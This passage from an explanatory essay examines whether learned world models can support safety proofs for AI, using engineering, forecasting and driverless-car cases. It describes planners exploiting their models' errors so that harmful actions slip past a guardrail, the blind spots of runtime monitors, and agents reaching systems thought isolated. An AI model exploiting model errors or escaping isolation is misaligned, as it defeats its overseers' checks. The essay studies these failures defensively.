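The effect grows slowly with the number of actions, but it can still get harmful actions past a safety threshold. Suppose every action does 10 units of harm, s is 2, and a guardrail allows any action with estimated harm below 5. An action picked at random would pass about 0.6 percent of the time. The action with the lowest estimate out of 1,000 would pass 99.8 percent of the time, because its estimate averages 3.5.

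In this example the planner does no extra damage because all the actions are equally bad. If the actions differ, searching can help. When the true harms vary as widely as the errors, the understatement for the chosen action falls to about 2.3s, and that action is safer than average by the same amount. When the true harms vary three times as widely as the errors, the understatement is only about 1.0s, so searching a fairly accurate model is a good way to find safe actions.

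Searching a learned world model for the safest action is dangerous when the model is least accurate about the most harmful actions. Suppose 900 familiar actions each do 10 units of harm, and the model's estimates of that harm have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Another 100 unfamiliar actions each do 15 units, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate will be about 6.8 among the familiar actions and about 2.5 among the unfamiliar ones. A planner that picks the lowest estimate will therefore choose an unfamiliar action about 99 times in 100, and do 50% more harm than necessary. The model's average error could still look acceptable, because 90% of the actions are familiar.

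These figures assume independent errors. If neighbouring actions share the same error, the planner has fewer separate chances to find an action that the model overrates. But if the model leaves out something that makes a whole class of actions harmful, every action in that class looks too safe, and the planner can pick one even without a chance error in its favour.

### Planners that exploit their models

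Researchers call this model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns a model of its environment and then plans or practises inside it. *RENEW* (2026) cites a well-known example from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned version of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing properly. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game more random, and so harder to exploit, the agent survived for about 920 steps in the model and 1,090 in the real game.

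*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π. A model is exploitable if there are two policies with

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π),

so that the model prefers the worse one. The paper proves that on the set of all policies, including those that change over time, a model always has such a pair unless it ranks every policy exactly as reality does, or one of the two treats all policies as equally good. Similar results hold for other large sets, and even a short list of policies comes with no general guarantee.

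The theorem is less alarming than its title suggests, because the two policies may differ by a trivial amount. The paper therefore defines a version of exploitation that allows for small differences, and derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid it. Short plans are safer because the chance of encountering a model error grows with every step, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula.

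On a task in which a two-link arm has to swing itself upright, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between the rewards its planner predicted and those it received, probably because the planner planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This is one fairly easy task, and a short planning horizon doesn't help much with harms that take a long time to appear.

### Building in the physics

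One remedy is to build known laws into the learned model, much as engineers embed a model in a reliable theory. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lemos and others, in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravitation from orbits. The network Vafa and colleagues trained had far more freedom and didn't recover the law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for that failure as unclear and studies which built-in tendencies would lead a transformer to Newton's laws.

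Adding a physical law to a learned model helps with a failure only if the law's absence caused it. In a real cyclone, the wind circling the centre nearly balances the difference in air pressure. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. But the version trained on every storm broke it about as badly as the version trained without strong storms, and could forecast Category 5 storms anyway. Enforcing the balance might therefore make forecasts more realistic without improving forecasts of unseen storms.

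### Pessimism where models disagree

Another remedy is to train several models on the same data, and to distrust actions on which they disagree. The planner then compares

average estimate of harm + k × spread among the models.

In the example with familiar and unfamiliar actions, suppose the spread correctly reflects the size of the errors, and k is 3. The best familiar action now scores about 9.8 and the best unfamiliar one about 17.5, so the planner chooses the familiar one. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) reports that targeted handling of uncertainty like this reduces exploitation in robot learning.

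Disagreement between models can understate their error because models trained on the same data, like engineers' rival models, can be wrong together. For example, five models that share an error of 4 might differ from one another by only about 1. Sun's five copies of FourCastNet all failed on the strongest storms, and Zhang and colleagues found that different teams' AI models tended to make errors on the same events.

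### Collecting data where the planner goes

Engineers can also use the planner's choices to find where the model most needs checking. They can try the action that looks best, add the result to the data, retrain the model and plan again. In the example, about five of the 100 unfamiliar actions look safer than the best familiar one. After roughly five trials, the planner would go back to the familiar actions without anyone testing the other 95. This takes far less testing than making the model accurate everywhere.

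But each of those trials does 15 units of harm. The method suits a robot arm that drops a cup but is useless for an action that can't be undone. Meteorologists can sometimes run the trial in a physics-based model instead. Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast AI model to guess which physics-based simulations are heading towards a rare extreme, running more of those, and adding the resulting storms to the AI model's training data. In *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), Hakim and Agrawal made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona and obtained a storm that took a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Our confidence that such a storm could happen depends on how far we trust the weather model that produced it.

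## Can engineering credibility extend to open-ended world models?

Meteorologists can check a learned weather model against a physics-based one because decades of forecasts have tested the equations inside it. Nobody has an equivalent for a human body, a market or the effects of a conversation. Many people who work with software or models therefore doubt that a world model for open-ended uses of AI could earn the trust that engineers place in a bridge calculation. Put together, their doubts make an argument like this:

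1. A proof that an AI system is safe tells us about the real world only if its world model is right about everything the system might do.
2. For living things and societies, nobody has complete rules, or enough data about starting conditions, to build such a model.
3. These systems are open to outside influences, so a good match with past data doesn't show that a model will be right in future.
4. People change their behaviour in response to policies and predictions, including those based on the model.
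5. In some systems, a tiny error in a model's equations grows until its predictions are worthless.
6. The harms people most want to rule out, such as engineered pandemics and mass manipulation, depend on living things and societies.

If all six hold without exception, no proof can rule out those harms. Each contains a good deal of truth, but most hold for only some safety claims.

### Where the difficulty goes

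In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used library for testing programs, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification that describes what a system does, the program that does it, and reality. A proof can connect the first three, but someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. In his view, the guaranteed-safe framework therefore moves the problem without solving it. He would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why, though he still wants formal proofs as one method among several.

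Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to check that its landing software wouldn't fail because of faults in its own code. The proof didn't cover the parachute, the Martian wind or a defective transistor. A proof about a physical machine is also a proof about a design, so someone has to confirm that the machine was built to that design.

Moving a problem can still be progress. On Ariane 5, a proof might have helped by leaving specialists only the claim about the rocket's path to check. This works well when the remaining claim is small and somebody has the data to check it. With an AI agent that gives medical advice to millions of people, the remaining claim is about how all those people and their bodies will respond, which is most of the original problem.

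### Rules and starting data

A direct way to prove that a new DNA sequence can't harm people would be to simulate a virus with that sequence inside a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. We also lack the starting data. Scientists who mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, collected 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes, and it would show one person's brain at one moment.

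Hatfield-Dodds points out that biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in a human body does. He understands Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to propose requiring a proof of safety for every sequence a DNA synthesis machine makes, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders of such proposals answer that they meant a narrower requirement, that a machine provably can't make certain dangerous pathogens. A program can check this without simulating a human body.

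A more ambitious reply is that the fundamental rules are already complete for everyday purposes. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything people normally experience. Experiments have tested these theories up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, at least ten billion times the energy of a chemical bond (under 10 electronvolts). This is very good reason to think that no undiscovered force will invalidate a proof about a bridge or a cell.

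But the reply assumes that someone can work out a system's behaviour from the laws. Describing the state of n interacting particles, each with only two possible conditions, takes up to 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, each suited to a particular kind of problem. They know something about what the good approximations leave out. For decades the standard method for semiconductors underestimated the energy needed to free an electron, and specialists knew to expect this. But for most large systems, physicists choose the approximation partly by comparing it with measurements, so they still need validation.

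Engineers can have complete laws and still not know which effects matter in a particular case, as the flutter at Tacoma and the cracking of Orion's heat shield showed.

### Open systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean showing that something is true, which is stricter than the engineers' use. In their view, this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is established independently and known to be correct. A groundwater model isn't closed in this sense, because nobody can measure the rock everywhere, and measurements from a small sample may not apply to a block a kilometre wide.

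Their example of an open system is a promise. Someone says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and work. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. The promise was sincere and the reasoning sound, but it left out a circumstance nobody had in mind.

Openness also makes a successful test weaker evidence, because different models can match the same data, as the baseball fits did. Hydrologists often tune a model to half of their data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues say that the test usually fails and the modellers adjust the model again, so the test becomes more calibration. They also cite a review of five studies that checked old predictions. None of the models had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because of an unexpected change, such as in the climate. If those five were typical, the true failure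 rate would probably be above 55 percent, since a lower rate would produce five failures out of five less than 5 percent of the time.

Oreskes and colleagues suggest that many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models can't be verified either, because the systems they represent are open. The argument is logically sound, but it applies to bridges too. Engineers still rely on bridge models because some systems are more open than others. A bridge designer knows roughly which outside influences matter and leaves a margin for them, and a laboratory can exclude most of them. Oreskes and colleagues also accept that a model can be confirmed to different degrees, depending on the number and variety of tests it has passed.

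The credibility of a safety claim depends much less on whether the system is open than on how quickly outside influences change the outcome and whether anyone can list or block them. A sealed tank and a stock exchange are both open in the logical sense, but an engineer can control who has access to the tank.

### People who respond to the model

Groundwater doesn't react to a forecast, but people do. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this undermines models fitted to past economic data when governments use them to choose new policies. A standard illustration concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

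unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percent. Surprise inflation lowers unemployment, for instance because employers see prices rise before wages do. For years inflation varies between 1 and 3 percent, and everyone expects 2. An economist who doesn't know about expectations will find that the data fit

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

perfectly. The government then decides to keep inflation at 3 percent permanently, and her model predicts unemployment of 4.5 percent. But people soon come to expect 3 percent, the surprise disappears, and unemployment returns to 5.

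The record already included an inflation rate of 3 percent, so an engineer would have found the new condition inside the validation domain. But the policy was new, and the model had no variable for how people would respond to it. This problem would arise continually for an AI agent that repeatedly acts on many people, because its behaviour becomes part of what they expect.

Lucas's argument doesn't make social prediction impossible. An economist who models expectations can get the example right. Nor does a reaction to the forecast itself rule out accuracy. Suppose an epidemic would kill 10,000 people if nobody published a forecast, and every 1,000 deaths forecast makes people careful enough to prevent 500. If F is the published forecast, then

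deaths = 10,000 − 0.5F.

A forecaster who knows this can publish 6,667 and be right. But suppose people ignore any forecast below 7,000 and respond to a forecast of 7,000 or more with precautions that halve the deaths. The lower forecasts then lead to 10,000 deaths and the higher ones to 5,000, so no published number can be correct. In either case the forecaster needs to know how people react to forecasts, which she can learn only by observing their reactions.

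### What epidemic forecasts achieved

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually thorough test of social prediction. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models that predicted weekly deaths in the United States, using more than half a million predictions across 79 weeks and 55 locations. A forecast that combined all eligible models performed better than any single model in it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the combined forecast in its public statements.

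Cramer and colleagues found that the error of the probability forecasts was three to five times larger 20 weeks ahead than one week ahead. That is a serious loss of accuracy, but errors can grow much faster. If deaths multiply by a fixed factor every week and a forecaster's estimate of that factor is 10 percent too high, her forecast is 10 percent too high after one week, 46 percent after four weeks and about 570 percent after 20. Real epidemics don't grow at a fixed rate for that long, because people become immune or change their behaviour, which also limits how wrong a forecast can be.

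Changes in behaviour were the main difficulty. The organisers asked teams for forecasts that allowed for every way the future might develop, but most teams made explicit or implicit assumptions about policy and behaviour. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. Cramer and colleagues also warn that forecasts may influence the decisions that determine the outcome.

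These conditions were favourable. Dozens of groups were predicting one well-defined number for a single disease, with new data every week. They mostly predicted what would happen as events took their course, so their success is little evidence that anyone could predict the effects of an AI system's untried actions. A model of how society responds to an AI agent would probably do worse than these models did, unless it only had to predict a short way ahead.

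### Small errors in the equations

A model could also fail because of a tiny mistake in its structure, even if nobody reacted to it. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) imagine fish in a pond. Let x be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A student's model gives next week's value as

4x(1 − x).

The true rule mixes in a small correction:

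0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5)x(1 − 2x² + x³).

The student's rule and the true rule never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. Frigg and colleagues started both from the same 1,024 slightly different values, so each gave a probability forecast. The forecasts overlapped fairly well after four weeks but had almost nothing in common after eight. When the researchers repeated this from 2,048 random starting points, the student's eight-week forecast was in line with the true one only about a quarter of the time, and almost half the time it was about as wrong as in the first trial.

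The student then opens a casino that sets its odds from his four-week forecasts, which look close to the truth. The gamblers know no more than he does. In 2,048 trials with a starting capital of £1 million, most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none lasted beyond 40. A likely reason is that small errors about rare outcomes can ruin him, because a fair payout is the stake divided by the probability. If he gives an outcome a 1 in 10,000 chance, a £100 bet on it pays £1 million, which equals his starting capital. Anyone who sets a safety threshold for a very unlikely event faces the same problem.

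A simple formula shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose a model makes an error of at most d in one step, and each further step multiplies any existing error by L. After n steps the error can reach about

d × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

For the fish, L is about 2 on average. With a one-week error d of 0.005, the formula gives an error of 1.3 after eight weeks, which is more than the range of possible values. Making the one-week error a thousand times smaller would delay this by only about ten weeks. If L were 0.5, as in a system that settles down after a disturbance, the error would never exceed 0.01, however long the forecast.

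Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in starting conditions grows. They argue that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model should first show that the model is structurally stable, which roughly means that all sufficiently similar sets of equations behave similarly.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that this gets the mathematics wrong. A model is structurally unstable if even one close neighbour behaves differently in kind, however small the numerical difference. So instability doesn't show that most similar models diverge, or that any of them diverges by much. They point out that the solar system is structurally unstable in this sense, yet astronomers predict it very well. The definition also doesn't apply to the fish, because it covers only rules that can run backwards.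 Values of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84 the following week, so the current value doesn't determine the previous one.

Nabergall and colleagues don't deny that structural errors can be severe. About a week before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, one leading weather model predicted that it would hit New York and another that it would head out to sea, because of small differences between the models. But they say that most small changes to climate and weather models make little difference, and that modellers have to look at the evidence case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that such criticisms fail. They restate the claim for models whose dynamics are structurally unstable, which leaves open how many important models are unstable in this way and how fast their errors grow.

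Nabergall and colleagues seem right that there is no general reason to distrust every nonlinear model. But their reply helps forecasters more than it helps people writing safety proofs, because a forecaster can tolerate a few badly behaved cases, while a safety proof has to cover them. Anyone offering such a proof therefore has to show that errors stay small, whichever side is right about forecasting.

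Whether the model is useful also depends on its purpose. After 16 and 32 weeks, the student's forecast and the true one look alike again, because both have spread out into the pond's long-run pattern. His model is useless for predicting the stock on a date two months away but good for estimating how often the pond will be nearly empty. Frigg and colleagues warn that this agreement may not return in other systems.

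### Guarantees from crude models

The replies so far defend the accuracy of models. A different reply is that a guarantee may not need accuracy. Consider a weight of 1 kilogram on a spring, passing its rest position at 2 metres per second. Suppose the spring's stiffness k is somewhere between 90 and 110 newtons per metre. After 100 seconds, that uncertainty amounts to about 16 complete swings, so nobody could predict where the weight is. But the energy in the spring can never exceed the energy the weight started with:

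½kx² ≤ ½mv², so x ≤ v√(m/k) ≤ 2/√90 ≈ 0.21 metres.

The weight never moves more than 21 centimetres from its rest position, and friction can only reduce that maximum. This guarantee holds indefinitely and doesn't require predicting the motion.

Cryptographers work in a similar way. They prove that no attacker with limited computing power can break a code, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as it seems, so they don't have to predict what an attacker will do. In both cases the description is crude but errs in the safe direction, like the three-level model of the water tank.

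This works only if someone knows that the limits are real. The spring calculation assumes that nobody pushes the weight, and the cryptographic proof assumes that nobody gives away the key. People have thoroughly tested physical limits such as the conservation of energy. Human behaviour has some comparable limits, since nobody can spend money they can't get hold of. But nobody knows a general limit on what people might do after reading a persuasive message. Even a known limit may be too loose to help. A model of the fish that allowed for an error of 0.005 every week would be sound, but within about eight weeks it would have to allow for nearly any number of fish.

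Engineers can also design a system so that it is easy to prove things about it. They only need to prove that the bridges they build are safe, not every conceivable bridge, and the ones they build follow rules based on long experience. A proof-checking program can confirm that a design follows the rules, and AI systems that write proofs should make this easier. The same goes for software written to be easy to verify. This approach provides a lot of assurance where good rules exist, but it assumes that the rules suit the new design, which was not true of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

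Design helps much less with a system's effects on everything else. A programmer can prove that her program will withstand a wide range of attacks, but proving that it will never damage another system is far harder, because that depends on faults in software she has never seen. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, even though every computer involved follows exact rules. Isolating the program would avoid the problem, but the claim that it is isolated is also a claim about the world, and it can be wrong. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems from environments that people had thought were isolated.

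### How much of the world a claim involves

A world model can represent far less than the AI system it is meant to check and still represent one thing well enough, just as the delivery robot's model can leave out what is in the parcels. This is the answer to a dilemma that sceptics sometimes raise. They argue that a model with worse predictions than the AI will miss things the AI can exploit, while a model that predicts as well will be as hard to build as the AI and probably as risky. How well the answer works depends on what the specification says.

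| Safety claim | What someone has to model | How people can check the model |
|---|---|---|
| A program never reads another program's memory | The programming language and the processor | Compare them with exact published rules, and test the processor |
| A robot arm never pushes harder than a set force | The arm, its motors and its sensors | Run ordinary validation experiments |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses listed sequences and close variants | The machine, and a way to compare sequences | Try harmless stand-ins for the listed sequences |
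| An AI system sends data only through one channel | Its computers and network, and everyone with access to them | Inspect the equipment, and hire people to break in |
| A new DNA sequence can't harm anyone | Human biology, and the ways people might use the sequence | Run laboratory studies, which cover only some kinds of harm |
| An AI agent's messages never lead to serious harm | The readers, the people they influence, and how all of them adapt | Study past behaviour, which may change in response to the agent |

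Engineers know how to gather good evidence for the claims about the program, the robot arm and the synthesiser. The claim about the channel is harder to support because opponents look for whatever the model leaves out, but testers can at least attack the real system. Biologists can rule out particular dangers from the new DNA sequence, but this falls far short of proving that it has none. Nearly every doubt in the sceptical argument applies to the claim about messages, and crude limits help least there.

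A narrow claim is easier to prove partly because it covers less. For example, a 1,000-letter sequence on the list of forbidden DNA has 3,000 variants that differ by one letter and about 4.5 million that differ by two, and a computer can easily refuse them all. But a harmful sequence unlike anything on the list will pass, and we need biology to tell which unlisted sequences are harmful. Someone could also order harmless fragments from several machines and join them into a harmful sequence.

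Many narrow proofs don't add up to a broad one. A company might prove that its AI system can't copy itself, open a network connection or alter its own logs, but the system might still persuade an employee to do something dangerous. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" must be incomplete, and looks instead for physical limits that hold whatever the software does.

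Such limits can keep a claim narrow even when the system acts in a complicated world. Suppose a bank's equipment prevents an AI agent from spending more than £1,000 a day. The agent can't spend more than £365,000 over 365 days, however markets move or people respond, and an engineer can check this by examining the payment system alone. But the limit doesn't restrict what recipients do with the money.

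## Keeping a system within validated conditions

Engineers can limit what a system does, for example by capping an AI agent's spending. More often, they limit the conditions in which they use the system, so that nobody has to trust its model far outside the tested range. They declare these conditions in advance, and during use they check that the conditions still hold and that the model's predictions still match events. If either check fails, they switch to a simpler controller or stop the system. Driverless cars are probably the best-documented example of this approach in AI.

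### Declaring the conditions

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) leaves the manufacturer to set these conditions, which include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings and type of road. The car has to detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate leaving the domain. At the boundary it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. A car at 100 kilometres per hour needs about 96 metres to stop at that rate, so a warning 50 metres before a fog bank would be too late for it to stop outside the fog.

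A declared domain is much coarser than a set of validation experiments. Seven conditions with four levels each make over 16,000 combinations, and test drivers won't meet them all. A car can be within its limits on every condition and still face a combination that nobody has tried, such as low sun on a wet road with worn markings. The listed conditions also describe only the setting of a drive and leave out what other people will do in it.

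### Checking the model while it runs

A car can measure rain with a sensor. An assumption inside a model usually has no sensor, but operators can test it indirectly by comparing the model's predictions with observations as they arrive. Hurricane forecasters do this routinely. Suppose a model puts a storm 100 kilometres along its track by noon, with a standard deviation of 40, and satellite images put it at 160, with a standard deviation of 30. The forecaster combines the two:

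K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

Here P and R are the squares of the two standard deviations, so K is 1,600/2,500, or 0.64. The new estimate is 138 kilometres, and its standard deviation falls to 24. The next forecast starts from this estimate. Meteorologists call this process data assimilation, and repeating it pulls the forecast back towards reality before its errors can grow very large.

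The same comparison can also warn the forecaster that something is wrong. If the model and the stated uncertainties are right, the gap between forecast and observation should have a standard deviation of √(P + R), or 50 kilometres, so a gap of 60 kilometres is unremarkable. A gap of 200 kilometres would occur only about 6 times in 100,000, so the forecaster should suspect the model or the satellite reading. Someone who only corrected the estimate each time might never ask why the model was wrong.

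Setting the alarm involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed departures. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a car that makes ten such checks a second would raise a false alarm about every 37 seconds with the alarm set at three standard deviations. At six standard deviations, it would raise one about every 1.6 years of continuous driving, but it would miss many smaller departures. Designers can catch some of these by looking for small errors that persist over many checks, though this delays the alarm.

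ARIA's programme includes run-time checks of this kind for its world models, but an operator can't tell from an alarm alone what to do. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a vehicle in use must keep checking whether the assumptions behind its validation still hold and determine what any departure means for safe operation. Learned models can predict well without representing those assumptions explicitly.

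### Handing over to a simpler controller

In one common design, which control engineers sometimes call a simplex architecture, a complex main controller runs the system while a monitor watches it. A simple backup takes over before the system reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover.

Suppose the AI-controlled water tank overflows at 10 metres, its level can't rise faster than half a metre a minute, the backup valve takes four minutes to shut off the flow, and the monitor reads the gauge once a minute. In the worst case, five minutes pass between the last safe reading and the valve closing, and the water rises 2.5 metres. The monitor therefore has to hand over at 7.5 metres.

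The proof that the tank won't overflow depends on the gauge, the fastest possible inflow and the closing time of the valve, not on the AI controller. Engineers can measure all three. This is a large advantage for guaranteed-safe AI, because the world model has to be right only about how the backup performs near the limit. Ammann describes future systems of this type, in which engineers would certify the main controller, monitor and backup as a single unit.

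The drawback is that the AI controller can't use the top quarter of the tank. If someone later fits a wider inlet pipe, the proof no longer applies, but the monitor won't detect this until the water rises too fast.

### Simulation in the rules for driverless cars

Manufacturers also have to show that a car drives safely inside its domain, and they can't stage every dangerous situation on a test track. The EU regulation lets them use simulation, but authorities can't approve a car on simulation alone and must run or witness physical tests. The manufacturer has to check the code, estimate numerical error, compare the simulation with real tests and add safety margins that depend on the remaining uncertainty. The results define the "envelope" in which the manufacturer may use the simulation, so the validation domain comes close to having legal force.

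The regulation requires the scenarios used to validate a simulation to be sufficient for it to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", but no general method can show that they are. It also asks manufacturers to quantify the uncertainty from their modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different modelling approaches. But different approaches can share an error, which the comparison would miss.

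A UN vehicle forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and the car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also monitor and report their cars' performance in use. A Japanese official explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and this monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs. That seems sensible, since a fixed test covers only the situations its designers thought of.

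The rules have little legal force so far. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. A parallel global technical regulation depends on each country bringing it into national law, according to the US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

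The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that fault checks miss because every component works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them, and aims to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios.

### A collision inside the permitted conditions

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car was crossing a San Francisco junction with nobody aboard. It had a permit to drive without a safety driver and was below the speed limit. A pedestrian crossed in front of it against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise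 car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but its software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.8 | She enters the car's lane, and braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The car sends the command to brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, then runs over her |
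| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a command to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

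The fallback therefore caused much of the harm. Such a manoeuvre aims for a "minimal risk condition", which Koopman notes means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Leaving the traffic lane is often sensible after a minor collision, but only if nobody is under the car. Choosing the right fallback required understanding the scene correctly, which the software had failed to do.

A check unrelated to pedestrians ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the software detected that the car wasn't moving normally. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Like the gap in the storm forecast, the spinning wheel was a sign that the model had left something out. The software never identified what was missing, and it didn't command the car to stop until four seconds after the dragging began.

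The EU rules might not have prevented this. After an accident, a car must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and it can't resume normal operation until its safe state is confirmed. But the car's own self-checks can confirm this, and this car had misjudged its situation. The minimum track tests include pedestrians who stand, cross or swerve in the lane, but not one thrown there by another vehicle, though authorities can add scenarios. A follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. Remote staff connected within five seconds, so the wait would have been short.

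Operators can learn from such an event only if people report it. Cruise's first two reports to the federal regulator omitted the dragging, and California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report any operation outside the declared domain within a month, which is useful but depends on their honesty.

### Driverless safety records

Later safety records are much better. Waymo, another American operator, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human drivers in the same cities and reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company produced these figures itself, but they are good evidence that a car can drive well within a restricted domain. They are weaker evidence about deaths. At the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average fewer than one death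 over that distance. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet does better would take about 250 million miles without a death. A company that expands into snowy cities can't count its earlier miles as evidence about snow.

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and these requests surged. Some cars waited in the road and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car, but it works badly when many cars meet the same problem at once.

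### What a monitor can't do

A monitor checks only the variables its designers chose. On Artemis I, an alarm set to the highest heating rate in the ground tests would not have gone off, because the heat shield cracked under gentler heating. General checks, such as the one for wheel slip, can catch many different problems, but only those that affect something the system measures.

The system also needs a safe state to go to. A car can usually stop, but an airliner over an ocean can't. At Fukushima the reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the fuel still needed cooling for days, and the tsunami had destroyed the power supply for the pumps.

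Finally, the alarm has to come early enough:

time to detect + time to reach safety < time until irreversible harm.

In the Cruise crash, the car had about 0.8 seconds to react after the woman entered its lane. Software can react that quickly, but a remote operator can't. The dragging harmed her immediately, so any alarm triggered by it would have come too late.

### Which AI systems can have a declared domain

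Electricity dispatch, one of the possible applications Ammann lists, suits this approach because grid operators already measure frequency, voltage and the load on each line, and know the limits for each. If an AI system's schedule moved outside the tested range, the operators could return to their conventional software. The backup has to be able to run the grid, because switching everything off would cause a blackout, which is one of the harms the operators want to prevent.

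A hospital's drug supply allows more time to respond. Its managers could specify a list of products, suppliers and delivery times, and a normal range of demand. An epidemic would push orders outside that range, and staff would notice. If the hospital held ten days of stock and took three days to spot the problem, it would have a week to go back to ordering by hand. A shortage of a drug missing from the list would be harder to catch.

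It's hard to see what domain anyone could declare for a general agent on the open internet, because the conditions that matter include how strangers will react to its messages, which no instrument measures. Signs that the agent's model was wrong might appear weeks later, where its operator never looks, and switching the agent off wouldn't recall what it had already sent. It's still worth monitoring which tools the agent uses and stopping it when its behaviour looks unusual, but this could miss harm from an ordinary action in a situation that the agent's model got wrong.

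The same agent could have a declared domain if its operator confined it to a copy of one company's database, with backups. The conditions would then be few enough to list, and staff could undo its mistakes. But it could no longer book travel, answer customers or do most of the other things people want from a general agent.
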